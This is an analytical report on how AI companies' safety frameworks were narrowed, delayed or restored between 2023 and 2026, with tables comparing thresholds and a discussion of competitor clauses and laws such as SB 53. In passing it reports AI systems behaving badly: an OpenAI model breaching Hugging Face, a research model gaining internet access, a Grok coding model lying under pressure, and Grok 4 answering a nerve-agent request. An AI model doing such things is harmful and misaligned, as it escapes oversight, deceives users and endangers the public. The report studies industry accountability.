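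The delay is also hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the argument for dropping the pause commitment. If a careful developer that pauses alone makes the world less safe, Anthropic should not have paused alone in November. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic considers a short pause acceptable but not an indefinite one. Amodei still believes that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But if a short pause is acceptable, Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause for a limited time, but it did not.

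The halt on general releases resembles the old commitment most closely because it lasts until a safeguard is ready. But under the old policy, outsiders could have compared Anthropic's conduct with a standard it had published beforehand. Now Anthropic decides when the filters are good enough, and if it resumed releases next week, nobody could show that it had broken a rule.

Amodei hopes to formalise the November steps over time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. If the framework sets out when Anthropic must slow down, regardless of what its rivals do, it would restore part of the commitment the company dropped in February 2026.

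## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI published its safety framework three months after Anthropic published one, and rewrote it in April 2025. The rewrite dropped one category of danger, cut four risk levels to two, and let OpenAI relax its safeguards if a careless rival got ahead. OpenAI started tightening its rules in 2026, after its AI broke into another company's systems. Its framework is therefore a better test than Anthropic's of whether a company ever restores a definition it has narrowed.

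### From four levels to two

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned to rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each model would get two ratings per area, one without safeguards and one with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

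OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only the High and Critical levels. A model that reaches High now needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. OpenAI said the two lower levels had played no part in how it ran the process. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that they had still helped people think about how dangerous a model was. Dropping them removed information more than protection, since OpenAI had always been free to release a medium-risk model.

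The change in how OpenAI judges its safeguards matters more. Under the 2023 rules, testers ran the same dangerous-capability tests on the model with its safeguards switched on. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons would get a low rating, even if a simple jailbreak could undo the training. OpenAI called this approach "flawed" and replaced it with a separate assessment of each safeguard, which could include paying people to find jailbreaks. That was a real improvement, but OpenAI also replaced the fixed limit of "medium or below" with its leadership's judgment of what counts as sufficient.

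### New wording for High and Critical

OpenAI also gave the two remaining levels general definitions. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", while Critical ones create a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". It then rewrote the specific thresholds, and not all in the same direction:

| Threshold | December 2023 | April 2025 | Easier or harder to reach? |
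|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | Helps an expert create a new threat, or someone with basic training create a known one | Only the second | Harder |
| Biology, Critical | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone at all create a known one, or makes a threat without human help | Only the first and third | Harder |
| Cyber, High | Develops high-value exploits against hardened targets, or carries out such attacks from a detailed plan | Automates attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and use of "operationally relevant" flaws | Probably easier |
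| Cyber, Critical | Exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects", or invents and carries out new kinds of attack | Exploits them in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or the same second test | Easier |
| AI research, Critical | Does AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding a way to halve the computing power needed | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Harder |

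The second row is the most worrying. Suppose a model could guide a person with no scientific training through making a known biological weapon. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would have rated it Critical and needed protections in place before developing it further. Under the 2025 version, the model is only High, so OpenAI can keep developing it with High-level security and add safeguards against misuse before release.

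OpenAI's pace test for AI research is also much more demanding than Anthropic's. OpenAI's example is a generation of progress in four weeks, five times the 2024 pace, whereas Anthropic looks for a doubling of the pace. OpenAI has a lower threshold, which a model crosses if it helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, but the only specific safeguard it lists for that threshold is better security.

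The cyber thresholds moved the other way. The first part of the 2023 Critical test was almost impossible to meet, because no model is likely to break into every piece of software. The 2025 wording mattered within seventeen months.

### Persuasion leaves the framework

In 2023, OpenAI took persuasion seriously enough to make it the framework's first worked example. The framework rated a model high-risk if it could write material as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI warned that a critical model would be a powerful weapon for controlling countries.

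Under the 2025 version, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria and planned to address it through its rules on model behaviour, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, published the next day, Goldman and Kahn (2025) described the change as OpenAI no longer considering mass manipulation a critical risk.

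OpenAI's argument is reasonable for ordinary disinformation, which a company can often spot by watching how people use its products, and which tests before release may not predict well. But it doesn't work for the old critical level, because an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything could surely do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Mowshowitz was also unpersuaded, and reported that OpenAI's own o3 model had evaluated the argument and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a subject for research.

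OpenAI created a list of "Research Categories" for dangers it wanted to study but did not yet track. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons there, along with a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Persuasion is not on the list, but OpenAI now studies two parts of it under other headings: social engineering as part of long-range autonomy, and deception as a way of undermining safeguards.

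### When OpenAI has to test

In 2023 OpenAI promised to test its models before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute more than doubled. A model trained with sixteen times its predecessor's effective compute would have needed about four rounds of tests. This rule was stricter than Anthropic's, which required tests only after a fourfold increase.

The 2025 framework covers new or updated "deployments" that might plausibly reach a threshold. These include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and major AI agents that it uses only internally. OpenAI will also choose a point during development for testing if its forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous before release. But the framework no longer has a fixed compute trigger. This change is hard to classify as a delay or a redefinition, because OpenAI changed which systems need testing and, as a result, some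 models get their first required test later.

OpenAI also softened other promises. It had said that independent auditors would check its ratings, at intervals set by its internal Safety Advisory Group. Now it will use outside evaluators if it thinks a release warrants them and they are "available and feasible". It also replaced the safety drills it had planned to hold at least once a year with continuous attempts to break its own safeguards.

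OpenAI published a changelog of twelve "key changes" with the new version. It lists the changes to persuasion, the two lower levels and the drills, but not those to the compute trigger or the audits. It describes the new competitor clause as a way to "clarify our focus on marginal risk", although the 2023 framework had no such clause.

### Astra and the rule to halt

By April 2025, OpenAI had not decided what protections a Critical model would need, a gap that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time. The framework's temporary rule was that OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified those protections. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

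On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It introduced stricter security and monitoring, and paused only the activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as the slowing of development that the framework required, but the framework's word was "halt".

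OpenAI could defend itself by pointing out that the halt lasts only until it has specified adequate protections, and that it announced new ones the same day. It had also concluded only that Astra might be Critical, not yet that it was. If this defence is right, the rule was much weaker than it looked, because OpenAI could end a required halt by writing a standard.

The slowdown still took considerable time and computing power. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Monitoring now used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI attributed these measures to the evidence about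 Astra and to a separate incident, not involving Astra, in which OpenAI's AI had exploited Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework, which Constantin (2026) treated as a full rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The promised update had not arrived when OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI justified the designation by saying that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems", which closely matches the 2025 wording. The first part of the 2023 test required success across all software, so OpenAI could have argued that Astra did not meet it. The changed definition probably made the framework stricter in this case.

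### What came back in 2026

On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, the structured arguments that industries such as aviation use, an "aspirational north star". It was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

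OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out protections for three stages: research, internal use and public release. A model must pass a review before it moves to the next stage. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI had again paused work on its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

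These rules apply to models during training, where the 2025 framework was weakest. They don't restore the old requirement to test at each doubling of compute, but monitoring every training run that uses tools may well catch more than that testing did. OpenAI says it did not monitor all such runs before August.

In May 2026 OpenAI again included persuasion among its listed risks, this time in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to comply with California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice. It lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as one of four main risks. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", sets no thresholds for this risk, and still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

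| Removed or softened in April 2025 | What OpenAI had by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Persuasion as a tracked danger | Listed again in the legal framework, without thresholds |
| Levels below High | A lowest tier in the legal framework for cyber, weapons and loss of control |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Named again in the legal framework, but the thresholds that trigger concern cover only biology and chemistry |
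| Tests at every doubling of compute | Monitoring during training, and a review before each new stage |
| Independent audits | A pilot with four outside assessors |

The pilot, which OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, brings in Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The pilot may go deeper than the audits OpenAI promised in 2023, but those were meant to be a regular part of the framework.

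Persuasion was off OpenAI's lists for about thirteen months. It returned only as a name, probably more because of the law than because OpenAI changed its mind. In its legal framework, OpenAI uses a much lower threshold for harm than in the Preparedness Framework, set at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. A danger can easily meet that threshold without being "severe" under the Preparedness Framework.

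The legal framework may also make some of the 2025 definitions harder to change. OpenAI copied its High and Critical thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons into that framework almost word for word, including the narrower biological ones, and must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to it. OpenAI has not promised to do the same for the Preparedness Framework, which it still uses for its own decisions, so it could rewrite the definitions there and leave the legal framework as it is.

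### How a competitor clause works

A clause added in 2025 lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

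Such a clause lets a company lower its standards long after adopting it, without amending the text. Anyone comparing versions of the framework would miss a reduction made this way, and would have to rely on OpenAI's public acknowledgement. The reduction might not last, though. If the careless rival improved its safeguards, OpenAI would have to raise its own to keep them stronger than the rival's.

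*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), breaks the decision into three steps. The company has to establish that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that matching them would not add much risk. A mistake at any step can lead the company to weaken its safeguards without good reason.

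The first two steps are hard because developers struggle to answer the same questions about their own models. Anthropic could not say for certain whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed its weapons threshold, even with full access to the model. It would have less to go on with a rival's model: public test results, which may overstate the model's capabilities, and what it could learn by using the product. Some safeguards are invisible from outside. A company under commercial pressure is also likely to overrate its own safeguards and underrate everyone else's.

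Whether the third step holds depends on the danger. If terrorists can already get help from a careless company's model, a second unguarded model adds no risk only if they know about the first, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing by using both. GovAI doubts that all three conditions usually hold. For harms such as bad medical advice, more users of unguarded models means more people harmed. The argument is weakest for loss of control. If each poorly guarded model has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2% with two models and nearly 10% with ten.

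### How standards fall when each company acts reasonably

Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could fall across the industry even if companies made these assessments perfectly. In a "race to the bottom", one careless developer sets the standard and the others lower theirs toward it. In a "boiling frog" scenario, each company makes a reduction too small to matter by itself, and nobody tracks the combined effect.

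The second could happen under a clause like OpenAI's, as in this hypothetical example. Suppose four companies each receive 1,000 dangerous requests a year. Three each block 99% of theirs and a newcomer blocks 60%, so 430 get through, 400 of them at the newcomer. Each of the three careful companies regards an increase of less than 10% in that total as not meaningful.

The first careful company relaxes its filters to block 95%, which lets through 40 more requests and raises the total by about 9%. The second and third do the same, bringing the total to 550. Each percentage increase is slightly smaller than the last because the total has grown. In a second round, each company goes from 95% to 90%. Each step again raises the total by less than 10%, and the total reaches 700. That is 63% more than at the start, although no company made a change that it considered meaningful, and all three are still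 far more careful than the newcomer.

OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival sets a floor, but all three companies could still eventually settle just above the newcomer's 60%, which would let almost 1,600 requests through. Measuring each increase against the original 430 would help much more, because the three companies together could then add only about 43 requests before someone had to object.

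### The companies' defence

GovAI found only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that explain why they have such clauses. Before rewriting its framework in 2026, Anthropic argued that it would add little to the risk if a rival had already put the world in serious danger. OpenAI similarly argues that a careless rival raises the risk everyone faces and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce it. Neither framework mentions cost, but safeguards are expensive and slow, and a company that is alone in keeping them may lose customers to one that does not.

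This defence is strongest when anyone can download a dangerous model for free, because a closed company's filters then protect the public much less and the money spent on them might do more good elsewhere. GovAI accepts that comparing a model with some baseline is often sensible. European transport rules, for example, require a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. But a competitor clause compares a company with a careless rival, and Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator that it may cut safety because a competitor has killed more passengers.

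Companies could also respond to a careless rival by trying to raise the rival's standards. OpenAI has promised to work with other leading developers on shared standards, with or without government support, and to press for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. If these efforts succeed, nobody will need the clause. In its August statements on Astra, OpenAI tightened its safeguards and did not mention the clause.

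### Google DeepMind and Meta

According to GovAI, six of the thirteen organisations with a published framework in October 2025 at least implicitly compared their risks with those of competitors. Microsoft and Amazon did so only loosely, by asking how much a model adds to the tools already available.

Google DeepMind had no such language in its first framework, in 2024. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of the protections "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, which is one of the few cases in which a company reversed a weakening within months. But it kept a narrower version, under which it may lower the security around a model if public models with weaker security can do much the same. It also still maintains that some protections have little social value unless the whole industry uses them.

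Meta builds the comparison into its thresholds through the word "uniquely", which its framework defines strictly. A model is critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose Meta and a rival each build a model that could guide a terrorist through an attack. If one model did not exist, the terrorist could still use the other, so neither model is critical by this test. If only one of the companies had built such a model, that model would have been critical.

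Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without its asbestos, but courts in some countries hold every mine liable. Unlike Meta's definition, OpenAI's clause at least requires a deliberate decision and a public statement.

### Twelve frameworks scored

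Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study for the research organisation SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria, mostly adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds, measures and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The study gives a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

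Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%, which means that much of the typical company's shortfall is in things other AI companies have already tried. The gap between the median company and these combined best practices was widest in governance, at 20% against 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

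The study found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific over time "without clear justification". Stelling and colleagues argue that without a changelog and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. OpenAI's 2025 rewrite suggests that a changelog is not enough, because the company chooses what to put in it. The study also recommends that companies state the largest risk they would accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. This may be more useful here, because any later loosening would visibly change the numbers. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating such a limit.

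The scores involve judgement, and SaferAI's staff helped develop the ideal they measured companies against. A commitment also scores points for being in the document, whether or not it is good or is kept. A company could therefore raise its score with promises it later ignored, while one with strong but unpublished practices would do badly. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies. The index covers more than the frameworks, but in less depth.

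A score also goes out of date when a company rewrites its framework. SaferAI's ideal includes a commitment to pause if safeguards are not ready. Anthropic dropped its general commitment to do this within months of receiving the top score.

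## Missed publication dates in voluntary commitments

Anthropic completed a test three days late in 2024. AI companies have missed other deadlines by much longer, mostly for publishing a safety framework or the test results for a new model. A postponed law takes effect on its new date by default, but a missed publication date has no such backstop. The delay lasts until the company publishes, so it can become permanent without anyone deciding to extend it.

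### The Seoul deadline

The sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris. The deadline was 10 February 2025. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not stay below them. Four more companies signed later.

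| When a framework appeared | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| By March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI (a draft) |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The deadline seems to have been effective in getting companies to publish. Companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and METR had counted all twelve by March. But METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the same twelve in December, so companies that had published nothing within a few weeks of the Paris summit still hadn't done so ten months later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that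 none of the three Chinese signatories produced a framework. Mistral, a French company, didn't produce one either.

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the original sixteen companies had failed to fulfil every part of the promise, and gave six of them an F. The ten included Meta, which did publish a framework, so the group was judging content as well as punctuality. The quick report fits the earlier argument that missed dates are easy to see, but the bad grades did not lead companies to publish the missing frameworks.

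IBM and Samsung show how a company can make it unclear whether it is late. IBM summarised its existing rules for governing AI, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Both could say they had published something, though METR does not count either document as a framework for severe risks.

Even the three companies that had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and so weren't late, have all since loosened parts of them. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its general pause commitment is hard to reconcile with the promise made at Seoul not to develop or deploy models whose risks can't be kept below set thresholds. However, the signatories had said that their approaches might evolve and that they would explain any changes publicly, which Anthropic did.

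### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model yet, but did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported this on 9 April in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, a week after a Google spokesperson told them that the documents were "forthcoming".

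At the White House in 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the best existing models. It made similar pledges under a G7 code of conduct that October and again at Seoul. Google published a six-page model card three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June, according to Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*.

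The passages that Nolan and Kahn quote from these pledges include no deadline for publishing a report after a release. Google called the March version a "preview" and said in May that a fuller report would come with the final version. The length of the delay therefore depends on whether a preview counts as a release. If it doesn't, the fuller report was hardly late, even though the public had been using the model for months.

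On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter asking Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, and to publish its safety evaluations on a set timetable. The letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, now has 63 signatories (PauseAI, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2025). The signatories also complained that the first card lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations" and that Google would not confirm whether government bodies had tested the model.

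Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. But it told Time magazine that it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release. Outsiders got much of the missing information from the later documents, but the institute had no chance to find a problem before the public had the model. Nobody appears to have traced any harm to those weeks, so the practical effect may well have been small.

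The same spring, OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model" and the company's own reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. That argument is fair if OpenAI had already assessed those stronger models properly. But Google's delay produced a short report after three weeks and a longer one after three months, while OpenAI's definition meant that no report was due. This is small but fairly direct evidence that definitions have more lasting effects than delays.

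### xAI's draft and the release of Grok 4

xAI met the Seoul deadline with a draft dated 10 February 2025. In it, xAI (2025) promised an updated version "within three months", and it repeated the promise when it reissued the draft ten days later. The next version, by xAI (2025), is dated 20 August, about three months late.

The draft committed xAI to very little in the meantime. It applied only to "future models not currently in development", and most of its thresholds were placeholders, such as "X%" followed by an example. Outsiders could not tell whether the draft covered Grok 4, released in July, because that depended on whether xAI had already started work on the model in February.

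xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless".

The AI Lab Watch post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* noted that the framework was late and compared the two versions. It also reported that Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards at release. xAI later said the model had strong abilities in biology and chemistry and needed safeguards to prevent misuse. Anyone could therefore use it without them for more than a month. Even after xAI published its framework, the model answered a direct request for instructions to make a nerve agent, though it refused about a week later. The late safeguards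 reduced the danger from then on, but xAI could not take back answers Grok 4 had already given.

The content also changed while the framework was late:

| | February draft | August version |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Future models only | Current models too |
| Scores on tests of dangerous knowledge and hacking | Example limits, to be settled later | No limits |
| Restricted questions on biology and chemistry | No limit | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 |
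| Lying under pressure | Example limit of 50% | Limit of 50% |
| When safeguards are adequate | Only if results are within the thresholds | No such rule |
| If a catastrophe is imminent | xAI "would" alert the police and shut a system down if necessary | xAI "may" do so |
| Who can get answers to dangerous requests | Vetted users, such as safety auditors | Also large business customers, and anyone if the information is easy to find |

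Some of these changes made the framework stronger. A rule for current models is more useful than one for hypothetical models. xAI also listed the critical steps in making a biological or chemical weapon that its filters should block. AI Lab Watch accepts that a limit on biological knowledge is unnecessary if a company assumes its model is dangerous and relies on safeguards.

That defence doesn't cover hacking, where xAI argued that Grok 4 was less capable than a human professional. Grok 4's test results were well above the draft's example limits, according to AI Lab Watch, although the draft didn't make clear whether those limits applied before or after safeguards. If xAI had adopted the example figures in May, it would have had to explain in July why Grok 4 exceeded them. By August, it could write its rules knowing how the model had performed. Anthropic's old promise to define its ASL-4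 tests in advance was meant to prevent this problem.

A week after publishing the new framework, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied in 71.9% of cases on the honesty test, above the 50% limit. The test compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure, such as when it plays a marketing assistant for a zoo and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living mammoths. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because the model was less capable than Grok 4 and people would use it mainly for coding.

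The limit had no exception for weaker models or coding tools. Elsewhere in the framework, xAI said that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks shown by one benchmark, which gave it some room for the decision. But it didn't acknowledge going over the limit. AI Lab Watch thinks the test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk, in which case the breach made little difference to safety. The breach does show that a company can publish a number and stop treating it as binding within a week, without editing the text.

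xAI published its next version at the end of December 2025, just before California's frontier AI law took effect, and another on 30 June 2026. More documents did not improve its standing with outside graders. It fell from fourth to seventh place in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and received a failing grade, as did Mistral, which came last.

### Anthropic's dated goals

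Stelling and colleagues complain that vague commitments make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept them. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap avoids part of this problem by giving each goal a target date. Anthropic (2026) includes a dated list of changes, which records the correction of a mistyped deadline, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the old wording. In this case the company was the first to report its own delays.

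| Goal | Target date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on retaining customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Started two by 2 April |
| Work out what extreme security would require and cost | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that proves which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved, under a broader name |
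| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete by 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Reworded in July, retired on 19 October |
| Build an automated system for finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak system is the clearest success. Anthropic compared it with participants in its bug-bounty programme on eight questions, each against three generations of filters. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests took weeks or months. The reported comparison was slightly narrower than Anthropic's original goal, because it used only the filters for biological weapons and the goal also covered chemical ones.

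Anthropic postponed its extreme-security deadline ten days before it arrived, saying it wanted the staff for a broader security effort, which seems a sensible trade-off. It met the new deadline, four and a half months after the original, but the finished work differed slightly from the plan. Anthropic built working prototypes and began using some of the controls, but did little on physical security.

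Anthropic had promised to update the public version of Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave, within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July it changed the starting point to the deployment of a model trained on the new text, and called this a clarification. If Anthropic revised its internal text on 1 March and first deployed a model trained on it on 1 August, the public would see the revision by 30 May under the old wording and by 30 October under the new one. The changed definition would delay publication by five months, even though the limit is still 90 days.

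Anthropic retired most of this goal eighteen days after its target date. It had completed some of the work, but had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended. It also stopped routine checks of its training data, which was reasonable because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The unfinished testing is harder to excuse because Anthropic could have set a later date for it, but instead removed the goal while it reconsidered which goals work best. It still promises to keep the public Constitution up to date.

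Anthropic's policy goals include a proposal on outside evaluators, due on 15 December 2026, and a framework on the pace of AI development, due a month later. The framework is meant to offer policymakers options, so it need not bind Anthropic. The company can also meet the framework goal by explaining why it decided not to publish a proposal.

Calendar dates have another weakness, because AI may advance faster than a company expected when it set them. Anthropic expected to finish most of its goals before AI could dramatically accelerate research, which it thought might happen as early as the start of 2027. In November 2026 it announced that, based on a forecast, it had already met its research threshold. Its system for recording and monitoring all critical AI development is not due until 1 January 2027, and its broad security improvements not until July. Anthropic could meet both dates and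 still finish some of the protections after it has built the models that need them.

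## What makes a safety commitment harder to weaken

Anthropic could retire an overdue goal in October 2026 because nobody outside the company had to agree. The measures that might make such changes harder mostly expose them to more people, give another body a say, or alter what happens if nobody acts.

### Why some laws last

The political scientists William Howell and Christopher Berry examined all 2,059 federal programmes that the United States set up between 1971 and 2003, and found high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations. According to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, these changes were more common when control of Congress had switched parties.

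Eric Patashnik studies what happens to reforms after they pass. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, he cited a study by Berry, Howell and Barry Burden in which a programme had a 4% to 5% chance of "mutating or dying" in each of its first ten years. At that rate, 60% to 66% of programmes get through their first decade unchanged.

The figure is close to the 4% yearly chance of reversal assumed in the simple model for a narrowed definition. This gives the assumption some support, but the study counted changes to whole programmes and doesn't show how often lawmakers restore an old definition. Many federal programmes also pay people or organisations that will fight to keep the money. A safety duty mostly creates costs for companies, so it is probably easier to weaken from the start than the average programme.

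Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* (2008) argues that a reform lasts if it changes the organisations around it. Congress ended federal control of airline routes and fares in 1978, and the agency that had run the system closed at the end of 1984. Airlines reorganised their networks around the freedom to choose routes and fares, and restoring federal control would have wrecked those investments. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, by contrast, removed many tax breaks but left the congressional committees and lobbies behind them in place, and Congress soon began adding breaks again. REAL ID fits Patashnik's argument well, since the states had already paid for new licensing systems.

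For AI, this favours a modest duty that starts soon over an ambitious one that starts in three years. Scheffler (2024) found that Congress and the courts have repealed or cut back several of the most consequential parts of the Affordable Care Act, some before they took effect and some with very little fanfare. He traces this partly to trade-offs between getting the act passed and making it last. The Cadillac tax looks like an example. Delaying its start by eight years made it easier to accept in 2010 but also gave opponents time to get rid of it.

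Politics at the time of the vote may matter too. Maltzman and Shipan (2008) argue in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* that divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate when a law passes affect how likely a later Congress is to change it. Supporters of an AI law have little control over either, but they can choose when to push for a vote.

### Publishing every change

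A changelog takes almost no effort to write and can show both delays and changed definitions, provided the company lists them. Anthropic and OpenAI both left significant changes out of theirs. It is harder to leave changes out of a marked-up copy, because software can generate one that shows every altered word. But a marked-up copy doesn't include the reasons for the changes, and it is of little use after a complete rewrite, when nearly every line is different.

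The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which has applied since 1 January 2026, makes some of this compulsory. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and requires their developers to publish a safety framework if they have more than $500 million in yearly revenue (Mayer Brown, 2025).

A developer has 30 days after making a material change to publish and justify it, so it can loosen a threshold, release a model under the looser version and explain the change a few weeks later. The act also doesn't define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025), so the company is the first to judge whether a change qualifies. In 2025, Anthropic called its narrower promise on insider threats a "minor revision". A company that sincerely saw such a change as minor might not think it had to justify it.

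The act's stronger provision requires a large developer to follow its own published framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. That is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered, and far less for the leading developers. The embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably hurt a developer more than the penalty.

In an early dispute over a framework's wording, The Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the act by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework seemed to require protections against the model misbehaving, and the group said OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI answered that the passage was ambiguous and that it had meant the protections only for models that could also work independently for long periods. No penalty appears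 to have followed. OpenAI may well have been describing its original intent, but the case shows how a company can defend itself under the act by interpreting its own wording.

Employees can see a commitment being reinterpreted as it happens, which outsiders rarely can. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists extended whistleblower protections among the law's main provisions. These give some protection to an engineer who reports colleagues for quietly raising the threshold for "meaningful assistance".

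Requiring companies to keep their own promises also rewards them for promising less. OpenAI wrote a separate framework for legal purposes and kept its Preparedness Framework for its own decisions. A cautious lawyer at any developer would suggest something similar, and would probably advise writing "may" instead of "will" throughout.

The EU's Code of Practice deals with this problem better because it requires signatories' frameworks to be at least state of the art, and the AI Office can judge whether they are. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models that breach the AI Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

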